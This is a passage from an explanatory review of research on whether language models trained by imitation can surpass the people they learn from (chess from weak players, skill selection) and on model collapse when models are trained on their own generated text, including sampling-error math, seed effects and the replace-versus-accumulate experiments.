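$$\frac{e^{q_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}e^{q_{y'}/\tau}}$$

Language models normally apply this function, called softmax, to raw scores, which are logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. With the printed formula, a temperature of 1 would change the distribution. In the example with three different blunders, the best move would fall from 40% to about 29%. At a temperature of 0.25, it would reach only 43%, compared with 84% in the table. The propositions hold with either formula, since both keep the answers in the same order and converge on the most likely one as the temperature approaches zero. In their chess experiments, the researchers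 treat a temperature of 1 as leaving the model's probabilities unchanged, which fits the standard definition.

Two further propositions describe cases where the vote always picks the best move. Proposition 3 has a single expert, who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random. If the expert picks at random 30% of the time from ten possible moves, they play the best move 73% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always takes the most likely move never makes a mistake, so it outperforms the expert it learned from.

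In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect in one field and guesses in the others. For example, an exam might have four options per question, with half the questions on law and half on medicine. A lawyer gets all the legal questions right and a quarter of the medical ones, for 62.5% overall, and a doctor does the reverse for the same score. On a legal question, a model that imitates an equal mixture of the two gives the right answer a probability of 62.5% and each wrong answer 12.5%. At a temperature of 1 the model also scores 62.5% on the exam, as Proposition 1 requires, but near zero it scores 100%. This works because the doctor's guesses are spread evenly across the options, so the right answer remains the most probable. If the doctor instead held a firm and mistaken belief about the law, the right answer and the doctor's wrong one would each have a probability of 50%.

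### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website that published about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of these games. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None of the models received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

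The models then played 100 games each against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program that the researchers had weakened and rated. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, which put the one trained on the weakest players about 500 points above the best of those players. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% of the points. At a temperature of 1, none of the models exceeded the ratings in its data. A rating won against a single program might not carry over exactly to human opponents, but the error would have to be large to account for a 500-point gap.

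The researchers also looked for the source of the improvement. They took positions from 100 games by the weakest model and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after moves sampled at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average from 37.8% to just under 40%. It made little difference in many positions but added more than five percentage points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%, so the model still missed the best move most of the time. Its gains came from avoiding serious errors at critical moments.

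The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not diverse enough. They write that a player rated 1000 "can be thought of as a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. In other words, weak players often see the right idea but make different mistakes in carrying it out, whereas stronger players may all be missing the same ideas.

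To check this, they took positions that occurred more than 100 times in their samples and measured how much the players' moves varied. As they had predicted, moves varied most in the games capped at a rating of 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. It also can't distinguish players who agree on a mistake from players who agree on the best move. The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to prove it.

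In a further test, language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and their answers improved as the temperature fell. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but the test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from, so it does not show that the models outperformed them.

### Who writes about what

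Proposition 1 depends on the assumption that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question, but real writers mostly stick to what they know. Cunningham had given this specialization as one reason an imitator could outperform people. A model that predicts the typical answer to a question is predicting what a hydrologist would write if the question is about water, or an entomologist if it is about insects.

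In the exam example, suppose the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the doctor wrote 90% of the text about medicine. On a legal question, a model at a temperature of 1 gives the lawyer's answer nine times in ten and the doctor's guess otherwise, so it is right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 92.5% of the time. It does equally well on medical questions. Each expert still scores 62.5% on the whole exam, so the model beats them both without a change of temperature.

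Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, as opposed to the skill denoising of the chess models. For two experts *a* and *b*, they prove that plain sampling can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where *r* is an expert's expected reward on question *x* and *g* is the probability that this expert wrote the answer to it. The two differences have to go together on average, so that the better expert on a question tends to be the one who writes about it. In the exam example, the product is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in both subjects. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is always right and the other always wrong, the model does worse than the first however little the second writes.

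To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by about 54,500 facts. They kept the structure of real data but used a language model to replace the names with fictional ones, so that earlier training couldn't help. They then simulated experts, each with its own version of the facts, some of them wrong, and generated paragraphs of simple sentences from each version. They trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs and tested it on completing sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

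In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model was right more than 80% of the time at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was right about as often as a single expert. Only about a fifth of the experts knew the answer to a given question, but the others' wrong answers were scattered, so the correct answer was still the most common.

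In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different accuracy *s* on each topic. An expert wrote down a fact with probability

$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$$

With α = 1, an expert who is 90% accurate on one topic and 10% accurate on another writes down 90% of the facts on the first and 10% on the second. With α = 0.8, the figures are 92% and 28%, which adds much more unreliable text to the training data. The model's accuracy rose as α approached 1. With enough experts, it became almost perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

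Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy when outsiders share a misconception and voting would fail. But their experiment appears to draw each expert's errors at random, so it does not directly test that case.

Selection also makes the model's answers less accurate where the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham's examples include conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and party politics. When asked in October 2023 about the character of people born under Virgo, GPT-4 gave a straightforward list of traits, as an astrologer would. If everyone wrote about everything, Cunningham suggests, the model would learn something like the average of their beliefs, and its answers on each subject would be less accurate than a specialist's.

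### Combining what different people know

Voting and selection work only if someone in the data has given the right answer. Cunningham gives an algebraic example where nobody has, which can also be put in terms of café prices. One customer has paid £4.00 for coffee with milk and syrup and £3.60 for coffee with syrup, so she knows that milk costs 40p. Another has paid £4.00 for coffee with both and £3.30 for coffee with milk, so he knows that syrup costs 70p. Neither can tell what a plain coffee costs, but anyone who reads both customers' receipts can work out that it is £2.90.

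Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization and tested it with questions that take two steps. In their invented world, a question might ask for the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. The first step is to find that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and the second is to find that its head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. Each expert now knew only one topic, but knew it perfectly. The training text included 80,000 two-step answers in which both facts came from one expert's topic, while each test question combined facts from two experts' topics.

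Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters, learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Shortcuts, such as always giving the most common answer of the right type, would have scored about 20%. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write the intermediate step, in this case Galadron Abyss, before its answer helped most, raising the score to more than 60%. The researchers point out that this makes the problem one of selection again, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

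They also offer a theoretical reason why a model should learn to combine facts. A model that memorises two-step answers has to store each one separately. A model that looks up one fact and then another has to store only the single facts, plus a fixed overhead for the second lookup. Once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than that overhead, the second method is simpler, and training should prefer it if training favours simple solutions. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the model should have learned the general method unless the overhead was very large. Instead, it failed on two thirds of the questions. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, however, so training had moved it part of the way towards the general method.

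In 2023 there was little evidence of the same thing in real text. Cunningham cites a finding that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training text. The model must have carried over knowledge from other languages. A Catalan speaker who reads English can do this too, and Cunningham admitted that he could not think of a clear question that a language model could answer and no person could.

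### How much of the skill claim is left

Whether a model can be "more skilled than the people it learned from" depends on the standard of comparison. Cunningham distinguishes four standards. A model can make smaller errors than people make on average, than the average of everyone's answers, or than the best single person. The most demanding standard is to do better than whoever is best on each question.

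The claim is false by the third standard, the one used to define transcendence. The chess models learned from players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300 and outplayed them all, and the simulated experts show that differences in knowledge can have the same effect. These are small models in artificial settings, but the mathematical result holds for models of any size, as long as people's mistakes differ or people write mostly about what they know. At least one of these is true of much human text.

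By the fourth standard, most of the claim holds. In the denoising experiment, the chance that all 100 experts were wrong about a particular fact was 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion, so practically every answer was known to at least one expert. The model scored a little over 80%, well below what the experts could have scored by always asking a colleague who knew the answer. Only the two-step questions meet this standard, because no single expert could answer them. Even then, two of the experts could have found the answer by talking to each other, and would have done so more reliably than the model.

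Imitation also doesn't correct errors that nearly everyone makes, like the shared blunder in the chess example. Other information in the text can sometimes help. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier model, Decision Transformer, which learned from sequences of actions labelled with scores for how well they turned out. When prompted with a high score, it could do better than the best sequence in its training data.

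A model can also learn from people's judgements to write better than they do, since good work is often easier to recognise than to produce. Cunningham reports that when Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters were asked to reward. It also doesn't test pure imitation, and neither does any comparison with a model that improves through rewards.

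The chess models made fewer of the mistakes that weak players make, and the fact-learning models collected and combined what their experts already knew. None of these models acquired an ability that the whole group they imitated lacked and that could not be put together from its members' knowledge, so the experiments do not refute this large part of the skill claim for pure imitators. Abreu and colleagues call acquiring such an ability "skill discovery" and leave it outside their framework.

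## What happens to models trained on their own output, since 2023

People soon began to post text from ChatGPT and similar systems on the web, where developers collect most of their training data. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned that models trained on generated text forget part of what earlier models had learned from people. *Nature* published a later version in July 2024. The paper is the best-known argument that successive models get worse.

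Researchers train a model on human text, use it to generate a dataset, train another model on that dataset, and repeat the process. Each round is called a generation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variety.

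### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. They consider statistical approximation error the most important. It arises because every dataset is finite, and it would disappear with unlimited data. A sample of text never contains words in exactly the proportions the model gave them, and some rare words are missing altogether.

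Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution it is learning. An example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. The curve will be wrong however much data there is, and it may peak between the humps, where there are few data points. Without the other errors, this happens only once, because the next generation learns from a single bell curve, which it can represent exactly.

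Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Even with unlimited data and a model that could represent the distribution perfectly, the training method may favour certain solutions, or the objective may reward slightly wrong probabilities.

These errors can offset or reinforce each other. A more expressive model can match the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit the noise in a particular sample and pass that noise on to models trained on its output.

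### How quickly random sampling loses words

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a model that is only a list of words and their frequencies. Suppose each generation draws 1,000 words at random, and the next model copies the proportions in that sample. This model can represent any set of frequencies and matches those in the sample exactly, so sampling is the only source of error.

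A word with a probability of 1/1000 should occur once in the sample on average. The chance that it does not occur at all is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If a word is missing from the sample of text used to train the next model, that model gives it a probability of zero and no later model can produce it. A bigger sample makes losing a given word less likely, but rarer words can still disappear. With a million draws, a word with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

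More common words last much longer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word which occurred *c* times in the original dataset survives *k* generations with a probability of at least

$$1-e^{-c/k}$$

A word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that occurred once, the lower bound on the chance of surviving ten generations is only 9.5%.

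The variety of the text as a whole declines more slowly still. One way to measure it is the chance *H* that two words drawn at random from the model are different. The next model copies the proportions in a sample of *M* words, so drawing from it twice is like picking twice from that sample. With probability 1/*M* both picks land on the same item, and the words must match. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the previous model, which differ with probability *H*. On average, therefore,

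$$H_{\text{next}}=\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)H$$

*H* halves in about 0.69*M* generations, which is 693 generations for a sample of 1,000 words and 693,000 for a sample of a million. If the chain runs long enough, only one word remains, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

Random sampling can therefore cause early collapse within one generation, but with a large dataset it would need an enormous number of generations to cause late collapse. If a model's output loses most of its variety within ten generations, something else is probably responsible. However, unlike a list of words, a neural network can bring back a missing word, because it gives some probability to words it has not seen in a particular context. An error in one context can also affect others.

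The temperature setting can cause a much faster decline, which more data would not slow. In the three-sentence corpus used earlier, "am" follows "I" two thirds of the time and "do" the rest. Suppose every generation learns perfectly from unlimited data but generates text at a temperature of 0.8. Each round then raises the odds in favour of "am" to the power 1.25. Its share grows from 67% to 70% after one generation, 89% after five and 99.8% after ten.

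### The Gaussian theorem

Shumailov and colleagues also proved a theorem about Gaussian distributions, or bell curves. Each generation estimates a mean and a variance from a sample of fixed size, then draws a new sample from the resulting curve. If *μₖ* is the mean after *k* generations, *Σₖ* the variance and *D₀* the original distribution, then

$$\Sigma_k\to 0\ \text{with probability 1},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W_2^2(\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k),D_0)\big]\to\infty$$

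Here *W₂* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem means the curve shrinks to a point while its average squared distance from the original grows without limit.

It would be natural to think that the distance grows because the curve shrinks, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is not the reason. For two bell curves in one dimension, the squared distance has a part that depends on the means and a part that depends on the standard deviations:

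$$W_2^2=(\mu_k-\mu_0)^2+(\sigma_k-\sigma_0)^2$$

If the curve shrinks to a point, *σₖ* is zero and the second term equals the original variance. The distance grows without limit because the estimated mean drifts. Schaeffer and colleagues mistakenly give the limit of the average contribution from the spread as zero. The correct limit is twice the original variance, but this is still finite, so their conclusion is correct.

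The mean drifts slowly. Each generation's estimate of it is off by a random amount, and after *k* generations the average squared drift is *k*/*n* times the original variance, where *n* is the sample size per generation. With 100 samples per generation, the average squared drift takes 100 generations to equal the original variance.

These averages are also misleading about individual chains. Suresh and colleagues show that the mean converges in an individual chain, because its steps get smaller as the curve narrows. The average across chains keeps growing because in a few chains the variance becomes very large before it shrinks, and their means move far. A typical chain ends as a single point at a finite distance from the true mean. With 100 samples per generation, its variance halves about every 69 generations, and the halving time grows in proportion to the sample size.

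Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, worked out how fast the samples would have to grow to keep the error bounded. In their simplest case the true variance is 1 and every generation knows it, so only the mean needs estimating. If the original dataset has *n* items and generation *t* produces *nₜ*, the expected squared error after *T* generations is

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n_{T-1}}$$

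If every generation's sample has 1,000 items, the error reaches 1 after 1,000 generations. If the sample starts at *n* items and doubles at each generation, the error never exceeds 2/*n*, twice what it would be with the original data alone. Growing the sample in proportion to the number of generations is not quite enough to keep the error bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. Growing it with the square of that number is enough. When the estimates are biased as well as noisy, the samples have to grow faster still.

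Generating and training on more text can slow the decline without any new human text, but it requires more computing power and cannot make up for the limits of the original dataset. Xu and colleagues note that a random error will sometimes bring a later model closer to the truth, but nobody can tell from the generated data when this has happened.

### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had trained on general text. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. They then divided the wikitext2 training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced a dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They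 continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

The models generated their text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete text at the end. It produces much more predictable text than sampling at a temperature of 1.

In one version of the experiment, each model trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and later generations received no original text. In the other, the models trained for ten epochs, and each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues report only minor degradation in the second version.

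They describe the loss when later models were trained without any of the original text as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This most likely means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It cannot mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, because the first model was already at 34 and the scale on their graph runs from 35 to 60. A summary by DeepLearning.AI, *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, gives a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation, an increase of 19 points. Even at 53, the model predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before it was trained on any.

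Schaeffer and colleagues examined the graph in the 2023 preprint and found that perplexity rose at first, then fell somewhat. It levelled off at about 38 to 51, which is 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity of 34.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in the literature. They think it counts if collapse means producing text that the original model would never have produced, but not if it means error that grows without limit or the loss of rare text. Their view about rare text is debatable. Shumailov and colleagues used the first model to score the later models' output and found a growing share of text to which it assigned a very high probability, as would be expected if rare text were being lost. They also found a small amount of text, such as nonsense, to which it assigned an extremely low probability.

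"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (2024) includes an example that starts from a passage about who designed English parish churches in the fourteenth century. The model trained on real articles continues with Revival architecture, but dates an "18th-century" church to the late nineteenth century. The next generation mentions a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation produces a long list of languages, and the ninth writes about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. The later passages are clearly worse, although the first model was already making false and inconsistent statements without having trained on any generated text.

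The later output was full of repetition, so the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the decline. When they added a strong penalty for repeating words, the models did even worse, and perplexity doubled. Repetition therefore isn't necessary for the decline. However, the penalty may have created its own problem by forcing the models to use less suitable words.

The experiment gives little support to the theory that finite samples are the main cause of the decline. The mathematical results mostly concern an unlimited number of generations, while this decline took fewer than ten. Beam search removes much of the rare text at every generation, however large the dataset is. A chain of models sampled at temperature 1 might have declined more slowly.

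In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Sina Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar problem with images. "MAD" stands for model autophagy disorder, after the process in which a cell digests parts of itself. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, in one experiment with StyleGAN2, a program that generates pictures of faces, the score for the difference between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experiment appears to have kept earlier images in the training data and added new ones, so it does not show what would happen to a model trained only on the previous generation's pictures.

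### What a chain of learners converges to

Long before language models became common, psychologists studied chains of learners in iterated learning experiments, where each person learns from examples and then produces examples for the next person. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this research to model collapse. It starts from a result that Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 for Bayesian learners, who combine the examples they see with prior expectations according to the rules of probability. Over many generations, the chain converges to those prior expectations, whatever the first learner was taught.

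For example, suppose a verb can have a regular past tense, "wringed", or an irregular one, "wrung". Each speaker has either a regular or an irregular habit and uses the matching form 90% of the time. Before hearing any examples, each learner thinks there is an 80% chance that the regular habit is right. The learner then hears one example, updates this estimate and picks a habit at random using the updated probabilities.

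If the first speaker has the irregular habit, the next learner has a 37% chance of adopting the regular one. After three learners the chance is 68%, and after ten it is almost exactly 80%. It would also be 80% if the first speaker had used the regular habit. Giving each learner more examples slows the process, but the chance still settles at 80%.

People seem to behave similarly. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned how one quantity depended on another, then passed their own examples to the next participant. Within one to four generations, the examples converged on a rising straight line, regardless of the relation the chain started with.

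In the list-of-words model, a rare form can only disappear. A learner that prefers simple rules can also replace it, for example by forming "wringed" from "wring" without having seen "wringed". Iterated learning can therefore explain changes to a language that sampling error cannot.

Guo and colleagues tested this on two models with about seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They started with 50,000 passages from a public text collection. At each generation, a model continued 50,000 short prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the results. They ran every condition five times, with ten generations in each run.

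One study measured how varied 50 types of sentence construction were. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of these constructions kept only 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend heavily on context, such as rhetorical questions and "It was John who called", lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Use of irregular verb forms fell by 42.7%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" survived.

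Sampling error does not easily explain how fast these changes happened. A chain that resampled 50,000 words from a list each generation would need about 35,000 generations to lose half its variety. The comparison is rough because passages are not independent words, but the difference is very large. Two generation settings also removed rare language directly. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and left out the least likely words, together about 5% of the probability at each step.

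One result fits iterated learning better than a simple loss of rare text. Researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For LLaMA-2, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In the researchers' account, learners first make a language more systematic by simplifying it, then simplify it so much that it can no longer express important differences. In human experiments, the need to communicate prevents this second step. When the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that another model rated most useful, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations, but keeping a random 70% did not help.

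The score also peaked sooner with a smaller dataset, after one or two generations with 5,000 passages instead of 50,000. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 moved the peak from the fourth generation to the second.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a similarity to Bayesian learning, not a mathematical equivalence. They also treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as evidence that rare words were disappearing. This exponent describes how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest, so a lower value normally means that rarer words make up a larger share of the text.

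### Random numbers that repeat

Some rapid declines in language models may be due to a software setting called the seed. Programs that generate text use numbers that look random but depend entirely on this starting value, so the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers again. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiments.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that this can be a serious mistake in a chain of models. They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. At each position in a text, vLLM draws a random number *x* for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to *x*. If a single seed applies to a whole batch, every text in the batch receives the same random numbers. A token with probability *p* and random number *x* then appears at that position in about this share of the texts:

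$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Averaged over all possible values of *x*, the share is *p*, as it should be. But if *x* is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 10%, the token appears in about 64% of the texts. The next model, trained on those texts, gives the token a higher probability. If the seed stays the same, *x* is 0.05 again, so the token appears even more often.

To test this effect, Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept 2,100 of the resulting texts and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, repeating this for three generations. They measured variety by the share of four-word sequences that were unique, which started at 0.98 or higher. For two models, they compared four ways of setting the seed:

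| Seed | StableLM-2-1.6B, after three generations | StableLM-3B, after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts, same in every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by all texts, new in every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Separate for each text, same in every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Separate for each text, new in every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Variety fell sharply only when all the texts shared a seed and the seed was the same in every generation. In that setting, variety scores fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 in seven of the eight models studied. With separate seeds, all seven stayed at 0.98 or above. Giving each text its own seed again did not fully undo the loss. One phrase had spread to every text that StableLM-2-1.6B produced, and it still appeared in 46% of them after the change.

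Separate seeds did not prevent every kind of decline. Five of the eight models still changed slowly, and the perplexity of their output, as measured by another language model, rose by between 33% and about 100% over three generations. The other three became incoherent. One, Granite-3.3-2B, was producing strings of brackets and punctuation by the third generation. Its variety score stayed close to 1 because the score counts unique sequences, even if they are nonsense.

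Most of these results come from one chain per configuration, and the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. It is also unclear how many earlier studies are affected. Liu and Han found the same setting in the code for one published experiment on model collapse. In one of that experiment's datasets, three quarters of the entries were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, but Liu and Han could not tell how much this had changed the published results. A repeated seed is unlikely to explain the *Nature* experiment, since ordinary beam search does not use random numbers.

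### Stereotypes in generated biographies

A model can also exaggerate patterns that are common in its training text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) examined this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the biographies. They then gave it the first 30 tokens of each one and had it write the rest, about half of the text on average. In each of five rounds, they trained the model further on these new versions, discarded them and generated another set.

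After each round, the researchers gave the model unseen biographies written by people and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women. They combined the differences into one figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

This gender gap grew from 13.2 percentage points to 19.4. After training on the human biographies, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds of generated text the difference was 43 points. For professors, the gap in favour of men grew from 22 points to 31. But for interior designers, the gap in favour of women shrank from 30 points to 21.

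Perplexity, measured on each round's own training text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over the same rounds. This means only that the generated biographies became easier to predict, and is not evidence that the model was improving, as a drop in perplexity normally would be. The falling perplexity and the rising gender gap would both be expected if the biographies were becoming more stereotyped.

In another version of the experiment, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 points after two rounds but was back at 13.5 after five. By then the model was worse overall at recognising professions, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had fallen to 24.6%, about the same as guessing. The gap may therefore have narrowed because the model was failing more equally.

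The researchers also trained the model repeatedly on only the original human biographies. The gender gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points, which suggests that generated text caused the increase in the main experiment. The MMLU score, however, fell from 42.1% to 34.6%, compared with a fall to 32.1% in the main experiment. Most of the decline in the main experiment came from repeatedly training a small model on a narrow set of biographies, regardless of whether the text was human or generated.

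## Whether keeping human text prevents the decline, since 2024

In most experiments that found a decline, researchers discarded each dataset after training a model on it. But on the web, new pages appear beside old ones, and developers can keep the text they collected before chatbots existed. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two ways of training a chain of models. In the first, which they call replacing, they trained each model only on the previous model's output. In the second, accumulating, they trained each model on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

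The OPT-125m models in the *Nature* experiment declined only slightly when each generation was also trained on a tenth of the original Wikipedia text, an early hint that keeping human text would matter.

### Replacing and accumulating children's stories

For their main experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" data are also model output. The experiment therefore tests the effect of keeping first-generation text, but not of keeping human text.

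The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and three Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model made one pass through its training data and then wrote a new dataset as large as TinyStories. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch, either on the new dataset alone or on all the data so far. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on test stories. For the column headed "larger synthetic set", the researchers discarded the original data and had the latest model write enough text to match the size of the accumulated data.

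| Model and temperature | Round 1, original data | Round 4, accumulating | Round 4, larger synthetic set | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M, T = 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, T = 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M, T = 1 | 2.06 | 1.94 | – | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M, T = 1 | 1.90 | 1.76 | – | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M, T = 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

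For the smallest model at a temperature of 1, replacing the earlier training text each round raised perplexity from 6.2 to 10.9 by the fourth round and 18.4 by the tenth. One of the tenth-round stories includes the sentence "She knew that sharing is always easy to share her meal with her mom." Keeping the earlier text and adding to it lowered perplexity slightly, to 5.7.

The larger synthetic set had as much text as the accumulated data but none of the original, and perplexity still rose to 8.8, so accumulating does not work only because it supplies more text. The researchers also varied how long the first model trained, in case a poor first model had made the later ones worse, and found no significant difference.

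Replacing the original stories with generated ones did far more harm at low temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, a token half as likely as the top token is generated only a tenth as often as the top token. If the next model learns this and also generates at 0.3, the token becomes about 2,200 times less likely than the top token. A model trained on such text gives very low probabilities to many ordinary words, so its loss is high whenever one of them occurs in a test story. When the original stories stayed in the training data, those words kept a reasonable probability, and the loss was almost the same as at a temperature of 1.

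The lower loss from accumulating may come from the extra training rather than from anything new in the generated stories. By round four, the accumulating model had trained on four times as much text as the first model, and small models often improve with more training on the same material. The paper also reports results on a fifth of TinyStories, where one pass through the original text gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three datasets of generated stories lowered the loss to 2.28 by round four, but three passes through the original text alone lowered it to 1.99, with less training.

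The language models trained on accumulated data also went through only about five rounds, and the stories for small children they were trained on contain few rare words or unusual facts. The experiment is good evidence that average loss need not rise when old data are kept, but much weaker evidence about what happens to rare human text.

### Faces and molecules

The researchers repeated the comparison with a program that generates three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. They started with 40,000 examples and ran eight rounds. When generated data replaced the earlier data, the error jumped in the first round that used generated data and then changed little. The error stayed roughly constant when generated data was added to the earlier data instead.

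The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress images into a short code and rebuild them from it, on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces. In each round, the latest model generated 163,000 new faces. When these replaced the earlier data, the models eventually produced only one kind of face. When they were added to the earlier data, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the generated faces became less varied. The faces still differed in major features such as apparent gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared.

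The accumulating model could still reconstruct glasses when the researchers gave it a test photograph of someone wearing them. The researchers suggest that glasses had come to occupy a smaller part of the space of codes, so a randomly chosen code rarely produced them. A language model trained in a similar way might interpret an unusual word correctly when a user types it, but almost never use it.

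### Why the error stops growing

To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of *d* inputs by a weight and adding the results. Each observed output also contains random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* examples. It then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model estimates the weights from these new outputs.

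The noise in a single batch of *T* examples pushes the estimate off by a random amount. Call this *eᵢ* for round *i*. When each batch replaces the last, the new estimate equals the old one plus a new error:

$$w_n=w_{n-1}+e_n$$

The errors are independent, so their average squares add up. After *n* rounds, the average squared error is *n* times what it was after the first. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had proved this earlier in 2024.

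When the batches accumulate, the data from the first *n* − 1 rounds together give the estimate *wₙ₋₁*. The new batch alone would give *wₙ₋₁* + *eₙ*, but it makes up only one *n*th of the data. The combined estimate is therefore

$$w_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,w_{n-1}+\frac{1}{n}\,(w_{n-1}+e_n)=w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

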